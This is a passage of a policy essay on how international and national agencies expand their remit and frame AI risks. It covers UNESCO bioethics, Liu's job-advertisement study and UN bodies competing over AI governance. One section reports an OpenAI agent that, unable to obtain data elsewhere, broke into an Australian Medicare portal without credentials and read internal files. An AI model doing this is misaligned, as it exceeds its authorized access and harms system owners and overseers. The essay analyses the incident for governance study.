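The word "tactics" suggests more calculation than the evidence supports. A health agency should consult specialists before it issues advice on transplants, and officials who call their work neutral may sincerely believe it. The three habits explain how staff can expand into new fields without much resistance, which is what premise 2 requires, but they don't explain why staff wanted to expand.

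Bioethics also counts against premise 3, that public bodies describe problems in terms of the expertise they have. UNESCO had no relevant expertise and entered the field by using outside experts. Littoz-Monnet concludes in the Graduate Institute interview that an organisation's resources are not fixed, since officials can acquire funding, expertise and contacts. So when an agency's description of a problem matches the specialists on its staff, the specialists may have shaped the description, or the agency may have hired them because it already wanted to enter the field. An observer would have to know whether the specialists or the interest in the field came first. At UNESCO, the interest of the Director-General, Mayor, came first, though his training as a biochemist presumably contributed to it.

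The three organisations still described bioethics differently. UNESCO staff talked about human rights, even after the agency recruited geneticists, while WHO staff talked about medical practice and FAO staff about hunger and food. Each organisation's original purpose seems to have shaped its framing more than its existing expertise did. If AI bodies behave the same way, a UN agency with no machine-learning staff could recruit prominent researchers within a year or two and start work on loss of control over AI, but it would probably describe the danger in terms of its old mandate.

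### Where governments stopped them

UNESCO's experts had much less success when they sought binding law. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) traces their attempt to ban reproductive cloning, which means implanting a cloned embryo in a woman to produce a baby. The UN General Assembly had already spent four years on the subject before passing an ambiguous declaration in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

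In 2008 UNESCO's bioethics committee considered a treaty at Matsuura's request. Its working group recommended one that year, proposed only "increased global dialogue" in 2009 after the treaty idea met little enthusiasm, and in 2010 again called for a stronger measure, such as a treaty or a moratorium. The American delegation asked why the idea had come back, and Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were. By 2011 the experts disagreed among themselves, and UNESCO dropped the matter without a decision.

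Governments had also limited the texts that did pass. According to Langlois, the 2005 declaration doesn't mention sex selection, gene therapy or stem cell research because states could not agree on them. Academics in bioethics questioned whether UNESCO's committee was expert or representative enough to lead their field. Yet the bioethics programme kept most of its allocation when UNESCO lost 22% of its operating budget. The United States had stopped paying in 2011, after the organisation admitted Palestine.

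UNESCO's staff thus had plenty of room to start a programme, pick the experts and draft non-binding texts, but very little to create law. The first freedom is the important one for premise 2, because staff can put a problem on the agenda without making law about it.

International bodies can also gain power suddenly and openly. In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) argues that the UN Security Council, the WHO and the EU have made "authority leaps" during crises, using the emergency to justify wider executive discretion and weaker checks. If that applies to AI, a serious accident might give an international body more authority in a few weeks than it could gain through years of work in expert committees.

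### What job advertisements show about AI

Bioethics is a single case, which Littoz-Monnet chose because the expansion succeeded even though it was unlikely to. In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, Liu tried to measure how secretariats in general respond to new problems, including AI.

Liu argues that senior staff take the initiative but choose issues that the most powerful member state cares about, because their organisation's money and standing depend on that state. A former senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said that its leaders "always need to be relevant" and try to address what matters to their shareholders. At the Caribbean Development Bank, the staff and many member states wanted more projects with private companies, but the idea had trouble reaching the agenda because Canada wasn't interested. Meanwhile, the bank did more and more work on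 gender, which Canada did care about.

Formal mandates rarely change, so they are of little use for tracking how secretariats move into new fields. Liu instead collected 630,500 job advertisements that 234 international organisations published between 2007 and 2024. Organisations write these for applicants rather than governments, so they have less reason to exaggerate. Several staff told Liu that advertisements can reveal politically sensitive work that official reports leave out.

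Liu labelled 3,106 of the advertisements by hand and used them to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model, which then sorted the rest into 27 subjects. An advertisement that covers three subjects counts as one third for each. An organisation's *focus* on a subject is the average of these shares across its advertisements in a given period. By this measure, only about 60% of the work at the International Atomic Energy Agency concerns energy, and the rest includes health, the environment and farming.

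To find out what the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed, Liu used a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that a subject takes up 5% of the new jobs at one group of organisations before an event and 30% afterwards, a rise of 25 points. Over the same period it goes from 2% to 3% at organisations that the event hardly touches. That one-point rise stands in for whatever would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the event is 24 points. Liu's equation is

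Yᵢₜ = α + β(Treatedᵢ × Postₜ) + γᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

where Yᵢₜ is the focus of organisation i in quarter t. The term γᵢ removes permanent differences between organisations, δₜ removes anything that affected all of them in the same quarter, and β is the effect. The method assumes that without ChatGPT the groups would have moved in parallel. Liu checked the four quarters before the release and found no significant differences, which is reassuring, though it is weaker than showing that there were none.

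The comparison group was 24 organisations with little connection to AI, such as an African bureau for animal resources. Liu divided the others by whether their lead state, the member with the largest economy, had begun to pay more attention to AI. Liu judged this mainly by the state's annual speeches at the UN General Assembly. In the 48 organisations whose lead state had done so, the focus on telecommunications and AI rose by about 23.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The remaining organisations, more than 70 in total, showed no significant rise.

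Climate change followed a similar pattern. Around the 2015 Paris negotiations, organisations hired more climate staff only if their lead state had given the issue higher priority. Within a year of Donald Trump's election in 2016, the focus on climate at US-led development bodies fell by about 26 points compared with organisations under other lead states, though this figure comes from just 11 organisations. Across all US-led bodies, the fall was only 8.6 points and was not statistically significant.

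Liu found no sign that governments were steering the work directly by paying for it. Governments often *earmark* contributions, which means that the organisation can spend the money only on a stated purpose. Liu matched the advertisements to records of earmarked funding for 90 organisations, and more climate money in one year did not predict more climate jobs in the next. In one of the four versions of the test, the relationship was significantly negative. Looking two or three years ahead made no difference.

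This fits the idea that staff move first, but it rules out only one means of control. A government can also make its wishes known through board meetings, senior appointments or phone calls, none of which would appear in the funding records. Liu ran the test only for climate, so it is not known whether earmarked money came first for AI.

### How much the AI result can bear

The 23.7-point rise covers both AI and telecommunications, which Liu combined because so few advertisements were about AI. Across all the organisations, AI took up well under 1% of the average advertisement even at the end of the period. The classifier also missed about a quarter of the AI advertisements in a test. Liu suggests that some organisations may have responded to ChatGPT by hiring for digital policy more broadly, but the rise probably includes a good deal of work that has little to do with AI.

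Almost all of the 48 organisations are European. They include the EU's cybersecurity agency, its data protection board and the agency that runs its large IT systems. For these three, more digital work could be ordinary growth within their mandates. The EU was also negotiating its AI Act at the time. Liu found the same result after removing the European Commission, which has a formal role in AI policy. But other EU bodies could still have been hiring for a law they expected to have to apply. The cause would then be new tasks from their principals rather than initiative by their staff.

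The comparison also depends on how Liu classifies three countries. American, Chinese and Indonesian speakers all mentioned AI at the General Assembly, but Liu treats all three countries as not having raised the priority of international AI governance. The United States preferred decentralised rules and a large role for companies, China accepted governance only through the UN, and Indonesia was concerned with redistribution to developing countries. The argument is persuasive for the United States but less so for China, since a government that insists on using the UN could easily count as wanting international governance. The American classification matters a lot because the United States is the largest economy in most global organisations. It puts the UN itself, UNESCO, the WHO, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union in the group with no significant rise, although the analysis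 was supposed to cover organisations whose core work is in other fields than the Telecommunication Union's.

Defining the lead state by the size of its economy can miss the country that has shaped an organisation. Liu describes Japan as the country that has shaped the Asian Development Bank, and uses the bank as a leading example of an organisation that embraced climate work. But under the economic definition, the bank's lead state is the United States, so the bank is also among the 11 organisations whose climate work was expected to fall after 2016.

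The AI estimate is not very stable either. Without the comparison group, the estimated jump in focus is about 21 points, with a standard error of 12. Starting the count after the quarter of ChatGPT's release reduces the jump to about 11 points, with a standard error of 9, which is not distinguishable from zero. Liu finished collecting the data in March 2024, so the follow-up lasted little more than a year.

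The 14 interviews mostly support the account of how senior staff think, but the interviewees had worked at bodies such as the IMF, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization. None of the interviews was about an EU agency, so they provide no testimony from the organisations that account for most of the AI result.

Liu's study measures how much work organisations do on AI and telecommunications, but not what the work is about, which is the larger gap for understanding which risks reach the agenda. It counts an advertisement for an AI policy officer the same whether the job concerns biased hiring software or loss of control. The evidence therefore bears on premise 2, but not directly on whether there is a slant.

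### When staff move without the leading state

Liu's argument creates an indirect problem for premise 5, which requires a slant that governments' wishes do not explain. If staff pursue whatever the leading state cares about, then turf-seeking is one way a government's wishes take effect, and both explanations predict the same hiring. To tell them apart, we need cases where staff moved without the leading state or against it.

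The IMF's work on climate is probably an example of a secretariat moving into a new field. American officials objected to it under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In 2023 Jay Shambaugh, a senior Treasury official, said that "the IMF should not be experts on climate issues", although the Biden administration supported international climate policy. Two years later the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the fund's core work. Liu interprets such complaints as a sign that staff follow the lead state's priorities but go further than it would like. The staff could equally have been following somebody else, such as European shareholders, or their own view of what threatens an economy.

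UNESCO's bioethics programme fits Liu's account even less well. Member states showed little interest at first, and the United States wasn't a member between 1984 and 2003. But the programme needed only a committee of outsiders and a small office to start. Liu measured much larger shifts, in which a new subject displaces existing work. An interviewee at the IMF complained that climate economists were "blocking the hiring pipeline" for traditional macroeconomists. Staff can probably begin work in a new field on their own initiative, but need a powerful government's support, or at least its patience, to make it a large part of the organisation's work.

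National bodies may have less freedom to move into new fields, since they usually answer to a single government. Liu suggests that domestic agencies might also follow political leaders' priorities but did not test this. Staff at an AI safety institute may still have some freedom where ministers lack the technical knowledge to tell which research questions matter. Weber thought officials had this kind of advantage over politicians.

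## How offices describe risks to fit their expertise

UNESCO recruited outside experts for bioethics, which shows that an institution can decide to work on an issue before it has the expertise. Premise 3 is that existing expertise usually shapes an institution's ambitions instead, and that officials describe a new problem in terms of what their office already knows how to do.

In *Selective Perception* (1958), Dearborn and Simon asked 23 executives at one manufacturing firm to read a case history of a steel company and name the problem its new president should deal with first. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives said the company needed clearer organisation, compared with four of the other 18. The question was about the whole company, so the executives had no obvious reason to favour their own departments.

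The groups were tiny, though, and Walsh's *Selectivity and Selective Perception* (1988) found managers to be much less narrow than Dearborn and Simon had suggested. Individual professionals can probably see past their specialities when someone asks them to. This may be harder for an office, because its forms, inboxes and job descriptions sort problems before anyone has thought about them.

### Owning a problem

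In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), a study of drunk driving in the United States, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield developed the idea of problem ownership, the accepted right to define a problem and its remedy. In the 19th century, Protestant churches largely owned the problem of alcohol and treated drinking as a sin. Doctors and researchers later took over much of that ownership and treated alcoholism as a disease.

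Gusfield separates ownership from *causal responsibility*, the accepted explanation of why the problem happens, and from *political responsibility*, the obligation to fix it. Americans mostly attributed deaths from drunk driving to the drunk driver, which made the deaths a matter for police and courts. But cars of the time protected their occupants badly, and customers could reach many bars only by car. Someone who began with those facts would have asked a different office for safer cars or late buses.

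The usual explanation was true, since drunk drivers do kill people. An office can therefore slant a problem without saying anything false, by picking from several real causes the one it can act on. Gusfield also noticed that some groups try to *disown* a problem. Carmakers and brewers, for example, had good reason to prefer an account that blamed the driver.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones study what happens when the common understanding of a policy changes. They call this understanding the *policy image*, and an institution with the authority to decide on the policy a *policy venue*. People who keep losing in one venue can look for another that will be more receptive to a different image.

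Their best-known case is American nuclear power. In the 1950s most people associated it with progress and cheap electricity, and nearly all decisions about it were made by two bodies that strongly supported it, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress. Critics then began to describe reactors as a danger to health and the environment, which gave courts, state regulators and other congressional committees a reason to get involved. Hearings in these new venues spread the critics' description further and drew in more venues. Congress broke up the Commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

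Utilities ordered reactors in 1978 and then none for several decades. The accident at Three Mile Island happened a year after those orders, so it can't have started the decline. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand could have caused much of the decline even if nuclear power's image hadn't changed. Still, the case shows that a new description can bring in institutions that previously had no say, which is part of premise 4, that descriptions change what gets worked on.

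Two organisations can also reshape each other's problems. *From Blue to Green?* (Maertens, 2019) describes how the environment became part of UN peacekeeping. Officials tried to reduce the environmental harm from missions' fuel use, water use and waste. They also described natural resources as a cause of conflict, which made the environment a subject for security specialists. Maertens calls the first change *environmentalization* and the second *securitization*.

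Greening peacekeeping gave environmental officials a role in some of the UN's largest operations and peacekeepers an answer to complaints about polluted rivers. But much of the work concerned generators, wells and sewage, which a mission's logistics staff have to manage anyway. Peacekeepers took up a new subject and handled the part that resembled their existing work. Something similar could happen if security agencies begin to talk about "misalignment", AI researchers' term for systems pursuing aims that people did not intend.

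### Risks to the institution

Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell argue in *A Theory of Risk Colonization* (2006) that an office that takes responsibility for a public danger also creates a risk to itself. They distinguish *societal risks*, which threaten people and the environment, from *institutional risks*, which threaten the organisations that manage societal risks or the legitimacy of their methods. For example, once an agency is responsible for food safety, its director can lose their job over an outbreak of food poisoning.

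Risks to the public and risks to the agency can then reinforce each other. The agency adopts a formal method for ranking dangers, partly because a method makes its decisions easier to defend. Outsiders can then check the agency's choices against its own rules and find new failures, and the agency responds with more rules. Over time, managing risks to the agency can displace managing risks to the public. Rothstein and colleagues call the spread of this way of working *risk colonization*.

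Hood's account of blame avoidance mainly explains how officials protect themselves, including through defensive procedures. Under risk colonization, this self-protection can also change which dangers they look for. An agency worried about its reputation would be most careful about failures that an auditor, journalist or judge could trace back to it. It would worry less about a danger spread across several agencies, with no record of who should have acted.

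It is difficult to test whether an office proposes a measure to protect the public or to protect itself, because most measures do both. A rule that companies must report accidents within a day helps officials protect the public, and it also helps the minister learn of an accident before it is on the news.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then retrieved both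 public and non-public data from the portal.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. It wrote that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

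The word "vulnerability" places the fault in the server, so the obvious remedy is to repair it. OpenAI sent the message to people who do such repairs. According to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

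Services Australia's cybersecurity team also treated the incident as a vulnerability. The team found the email about 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox, began checking the flaw after the weekend, and confirmed it on 15 September. The agency was strengthening its systems by then. But Information Age found that the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute took nine days to learn of the incident.

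OpenAI had chosen the label before Services Australia's staff saw it, so this is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it looks. A careful team would also check a stranger's claim before alarming the Prime Minister. The AI Safety Institute waited as long as everybody else, which is more telling. It was clear from the email that an AI model had found the flaw, so staff who thought of the incident as AI misbehaviour might have contacted the institute at once, though nobody can know whether they would have.

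After the government announced the breach, ministers described it differently. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese stressed the company's conduct. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that an inquiry would look at whether it could face criminal charges, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). This describes a failure by a company and suggests reporting deadlines and penalties as remedies. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for government services, talked about the infrastructure behind the portal. She said officials had closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems, which are remedies for an intrusion.

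Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, blamed the AI. He said the agent had engaged in "misaligned behavior" when it could not get the information it was seeking, and he called the incident a warning about technology developed without safeguards. He compared the portal to a field behind a fence that wasn't particularly high, which the agent had climbed although nobody had asked it to. Better security on the portal would be one remedy, but Marles was more worried about the agent's behavior, which only a change in how companies train and control their agents could prevent. OpenAI's public statement, that its models "took actions we did not intend", was much closer to Marles's description than to the company's original email.

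Marles is also the defence minister, so under premise 3 we would expect him to talk about enemies and espionage. But ministers can draw on briefings from many offices, so what they say is weak evidence about any one office's habits.

Describing the incident as a privacy breach would have implied a different remedy, such as finding and notifying the people whose records had leaked. But the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, and the portal held aggregate figures. White reports that Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, complained of "a bit of a disregard" of existing legal frameworks in discussions of frontier AI. She was speaking about frontier firms in general, and she named cybersecurity frameworks as the most relevant. Her implied remedy was to apply existing law, which is natural for a regulator to suggest, but she didn't stretch the idea of privacy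 to cover the incident.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency, fits premise 3 better. After the announcement, it warned organisations that AI agents might take actions nobody had asked for. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that the centre gave its guidance a title about the risks of AI misalignment, but urged organisations to use authentication safeguards, keep their systems up to date and improve their incident response plans. A security agency would recommend roughly the same measures against human hackers.

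Like the peacekeepers, the centre applied its existing methods to a new subject. It also had a good reason to do so, because a hospital or a bank cannot retrain OpenAI's model but can install an update. The advice therefore fits the centre's expertise, its mandate and its readers' needs, and we can't tell from this case which of these explains it.

Government staff were also concerned about institutional risk. In the tabled messages, they worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The inquiry had to explain why Australia's own security agencies had missed the intrusion. By November the government had accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its agencies, but hadn't released the full report, apparently for national security reasons. Marles said the review showed that the country had "really good cybersecurity protections" and that its agencies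 were among the best in the world, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Because government agencies conducted the review, it is not an ideal source for that conclusion.

Despite the concern for reputation, the danger to the public still received attention. The government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies, and wants the AI Safety Institute to assess models independently. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers who don't take reasonable steps to stop their models' harmful conduct. These remedies go well beyond repairing servers, which was the specialty of the officials who first handled the incident.

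The original description may have influenced the reporting rules. According to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), the government was expected in September to require reports of rogue AI agents, with the Australian Signals Directorate involved. By November, according to Information Age, the plan would require companies to notify the government rapidly of "cybersecurity incidents". If the law uses that term, a company might not have to report an agent that deceived its supervisors without breaking into anything. The difference could also be loose wording in a press conference, and the government does not plan to introduce the legislation until 2027.

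Organisations outside government also described the risks in ways that fit their expertise. In late September, OpenAI apologised for its response, saying "We should have handled our response better." Its remedies included a task force in Australia. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find capable professionals to test models and investigate accidents. The question was fair, and the society's members would presumably be glad to do that work.

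The Medicare case supports a modest version of premise 3. Specialists turned to familiar remedies, most clearly at the Cyber Security Centre, but they soon lost control of how the incident was described. It was dramatic enough to attract the Prime Minister's attention, and several descriptions were competing within a day of the announcement. An office's first description probably matters more when a danger is dull or hypothetical and nobody senior is paying attention.

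### How a danger ends up without an owner

Several offices wanted a say in the Medicare case, but a danger can also fail to interest any office. Bachrach and Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that political scientists studied only the decisions people make openly, and so missed an important kind of power, which is the power to keep a question from coming up. They give the example of a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting and then says nothing, perhaps because the others would think it disloyal, so the minutes would show no dispute.

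*Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) uses the word *nondecision* for cases where the dominant values, the rules of the game and existing power relations keep a grievance from becoming an issue that demands a decision. An AI example would be a budget form that asks each unit to list the complaints it resolved last year. A unit working on loss of control would have nothing to enter, even if the people who designed the form had no opinion about that risk.

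Critics objected that nobody can observe an event that doesn't happen, and that a determined researcher could find nondecisions everywhere. Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) offers a partial answer by comparing neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. One company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, and Crenson argues that its reputation for power discouraged people from raising the subject even when the company did nothing. The comparison works because both cities had dirty air. A similar comparison is harder to make for AI catastrophes because people disagree about how large the danger is.

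Among advocacy groups and international organisations, a few central organisations act as *gatekeepers*, whose choices signal to the rest which causes are serious. R. Charli Carpenter's study of them, *"Lost" Causes* (2014), drew on surveys and focus groups with people who work on human security, and on close studies of campaigns that had trouble getting attention. She found that gatekeepers considered a cause's merits, but also who was promoting it, how it would fit their existing work and how it would affect their relations with other organisations. A cause that overlapped with several fields could lose out because each organisation thought it belonged to another.

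One of her cases is the campaign against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The roboticist Noel Sharkey began warning publicly about them in 2007, and in 2009 he and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The leading organisations on weapons and the laws of war, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, did not at first take up the call for a ban. The weapons were mostly hypothetical, and there were no victims to interview. The people raising the alarm were academics rather than experienced campaigners, and many listeners thought they sounded like science-fiction fans.

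Human Rights Watch changed its position in November 2012, when it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in its report *Losing Humanity*. A coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following April, and governments held their first international meeting on the subject in Geneva in 2014. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four.

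There were still no known victims of fully autonomous weapons in 2012, so new evidence of harm doesn't explain the change well. But drone warfare had grown a lot in the meantime, which made the warnings easier to believe. The case suggests that neglect can end quickly once a central organisation adopts a cause. It also counts against the idea that professional habits determine an agenda, because Human Rights Watch usually documents abuses that have already happened, but took up this danger before there were any known abuses to document.

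Extreme risks are also neglected for reasons that don't depend on any gatekeeper. Wiener (2016) calls this neglect *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. People fail to prepare for a catastrophe because it is so rare, even though experts consider it important. In a tragedy of the commons such as overfishing, by contrast, people can see the damage but each gains by adding to it. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember an example, and human extinction has no examples to remember. They also feel less concern per victim as the number of victims rises, which Wiener calls mass numbing. Finally, the threat of punishment deters people less if the disaster would destroy the courts.

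These reasons apply to voters, ministers and officials, so they compete with turf as an explanation. If everyone neglects extreme risks, an agency that does the same is typical. The first reason also implies that attention should rise after near misses. Ministers who had never discussed misaligned AI could discuss the Medicare agent in some detail, though it did little damage. Turf theory isn't needed to explain that reaction, since the incident gave them an example to remember.

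Boyd and Wilson (2020) tried to measure the neglect in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers and More Could Be Done in Considering Them at the International Governance Level*. They searched the UN Digital Library for discussions of existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of humanity or its civilisation, and sorted the mentions by type of danger. Nuclear war accounted for 67 of the 97 mentions, or 69%. The other 30 covered all other dangers and existential risk as a general category.

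The result fits the idea that a danger gets attention only if an institution is responsible for it. For decades, the UN has had disarmament committees, a disarmament office and regular treaty conferences that deal with nuclear weapons, all of which produce documents. But governments created those bodies because they feared nuclear war, so attention to the danger may have led to the institutions.

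The count also records language rather than work, so it can miss health officials who prepare for a terrible pandemic without calling it existential. Many UN documents contain governments' own words, so the lack of mentions may reflect member states more than secretariats. Boyd and Wilson favour more UN attention to these risks, but their numbers alone don't show how much would be right. They published before ChatGPT's release, so the study can serve as a baseline for AI but doesn't cover what UN bodies have done since 2022.

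### What premise 3 predicts

The predictions below are inferences from premise 3 and may or may not have come true. Because an office's expertise usually matches its mandate, the last column focuses on choices the office was free to make.

| Body | Should emphasise | Should neglect | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms agency | Unequal access, unreliable networks, incompatible systems | AI that escapes human control while the network runs perfectly | Staff start and keep up work on loss of control without a request from member states |
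| Ethics and culture agency | Stereotypes, discrimination, loss of languages | Hacking and help with biological weapons | It spends unrestricted money on these dangers in preference to bias |
| Standards committee | Risks that a company can document and an auditor can check | Dangers with no agreed measure, such as a model that deceives its testers | It adopts a requirement for such a danger before an accepted test exists |
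| Model-testing institute | Abilities and misbehaviour that show up in experiments on a model | Job loss and other harms that appear only after wide use | It chooses to give such harms a large, lasting share of its staff |
| Intelligence agency | Hostile states, espionage, theft of models | Accidents without an enemy, and harm from its own government's use of AI | It gives repeated warnings about accidents at domestic companies before an incident forces the issue |

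The Australian guidance on misalignment is a partial exception to the last row, since a branch of an intelligence agency warned about an AI accident that no enemy caused. But the branch issued its warning only after the Prime Minister had announced the breach, and its advice was about defending computers. A warning issued before the breach, or advice on how developers should train and supervise their agents, would be a stronger exception.

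## UN agencies and the competition over AI

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, which works on AI ethics, both took up AI before ChatGPT's release, so their record can be compared with the first two rows of that table. Two more bodies, an office in New York and a committee of agencies, claim the job of coordinating the UN's work on AI.

### Who claims what

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, manages radio frequencies, writes technical standards for networks and helps poorer countries get online. Its staff held the first AI for Good summit in 2017, but its member states didn't pass a general resolution on AI until 2022. The staff evidently could act before the member states did, as premise 2 requires.

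At the July 2026 summit, the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission of more than 40 heads of state, UN leaders and company executives. Its job is to expand access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The ITU says 2.2 billion people are still offline. The commission seems to extend the ITU's old work on connectivity to AI, and is modelled on the Broadband Commission that the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010.

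The summit also launched an ITU group on verifying the identity of AI agents, a topic closer to loss of control. A telecoms engineer would naturally think of an agent as something on a network that other machines need to recognise. Verification doesn't stop an agent from doing things nobody asked it to do, but it would let investigators find out whose agent it was.

UNESCO's claim rests on its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021. UNESCO approached AI through human rights, as it had bioethics. The Recommendation covers UNESCO's traditional fields of culture, education and communication, but also health, labour and the environment, which other UN agencies regard as theirs. It opposes using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, and says that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to a machine.

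The Recommendation's principles on safety and human oversight mostly concern people's duty to stay responsible for what a system does. The Recommendation hardly mentions the possibility that a capable system might evade its overseers, which few governments would have raised in 2021 either.

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is part of the UN Secretariat in New York and works for the Secretary-General, António Guterres. It grew out of the office of his technology envoy and took its present name in 2025. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is a former Indian diplomat. The office is best at bringing governments, companies and experts together.

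Gill's staff supported the outside experts who wrote the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in 2024. The experts covered a wide range of risks, but one of their main worries was that gaps in coordination could split the world into incompatible AI regimes. They also wrote that the UN system itself lacked coordination. This diagnosis is very convenient for a coordinating office like Gill's, although it may well be correct.

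The ITU and UNESCO lead the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, through which UN organisations coordinate their work. In 2024 the group produced the *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance*, which is mostly an inventory of UN instruments and institutional models that could apply to AI and does little to rank the risks. In effect, it advises the UN to build on what it already has, which suits existing organisations. An inventory like this also leaves out any danger that no treaty or agency covers.

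The ITU emphasises access and UNESCO emphasises rights and culture, as premise 3 predicts, but their formal mandates would have led them to the same subjects anyway.

### Who would serve the scientific panel

In 2025 governments negotiated the terms of two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both needed a secretariat. The most direct testimony that UN bodies were competing with one another comes from *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

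In Oweke's account, UN bodies' digital mandates often clash, and the bodies compete harder as donors give less. They fight over mandates and lobby governments to negotiate positions that strengthen one body at another's expense. Some also base their advice to governments on self-serving readings of the rules. These readings would be hard for an outsider to catch, because delegates often depend on UN staff to tell them what the rules allow. Oweke adds that governments were unwilling to give the panel's secretariat to ODET and turned to the wider group of agencies instead.

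Oweke names no body and no incident, so nobody can check the individual charges. He was also a party to the negotiations, and his bloc wanted governments to have more influence over the panel than they got. But readers can check the claim about the secretariat, because successive drafts of the resolution are public.

In February 2025, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed only a secretariat "located within the UN, in coordination with UN agencies". Two weeks later the Group of 77 (2025), the bloc of developing countries, said it was still discussing the wording internally. The first full draft followed on 19 March and named ODET, the ITU and UNESCO to provide support, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Civil-society groups then complained in Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global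 Dialogue* that the UN human rights office had no defined role.

By June all three names had been removed. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), referred only to "UN system-wide capacities". The third (United Nations, 2025) added the Inter-Agency Working Group. Governments adopted that wording almost unchanged on 26 August in the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

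The drafts partly support Oweke. Governments removed ODET's name, but they also removed the ITU and UNESCO, and none of these drafts would have given ODET the job alone. Distrust of the new office would explain the deletion, but so would the ordinary diplomatic wish to avoid annoying organisations left off the list. The ITU and UNESCO fared better than ODET, since they lead the group that the final text names.

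ODET coordinates the panel's secretariat anyway. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) already described ODET as the secretariat three weeks after the vote. The staff list in the panel's first report has 21 names, nine of them from ODET, including Gill as coordinator. Three editors come from the United Nations University. Of the nine rapporteurs, five work for the ITU or UNESCO and two for the human rights office, so every party to the dispute is represented. The resolution had asked the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate" support, a vague term that left officials a lot of discretion.

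The work came with no new budget. The resolution directed the Secretary-General to use existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, and ODET staff handle the fundraising. Chatham House reported concerns that money from technology firms might compromise the new bodies' independence. The panel's listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy created by eBay's founder. If UN bodies competed for this work, they were probably seeking influence, status and a stronger case to present to donors, rather than an immediate increase in funds.

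The third revision also included a paragraph on how the UN's specialised agencies should contribute to AI training and expertise within their own mandates, while the second had no similar paragraph. Oweke says agencies lobby for this kind of language, but developing countries that rely on the agencies' training had their own reasons to want it.

This is decent evidence for premise 1, that officials gain from holding jurisdiction, but it has little to do with risk. The drafts show a disagreement about who would do the work, but no sign that the ITU wanted the panel to study one danger and UNESCO another.

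### When overlap is justified

AI affects all the agencies' fields, which is a good answer to the charge that they are duplicating one another's work. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. UNESCO could justify working on this as a failure of language technology, the World Health Organization as a threat to patients, and the ITU as a gap in testing. A single AI agency would have to hire people from all three fields.

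Outside groups often want more overlap too. The signatories of the joint letter asked for another UN office to get involved, though they were unlikely to gain a budget from it.

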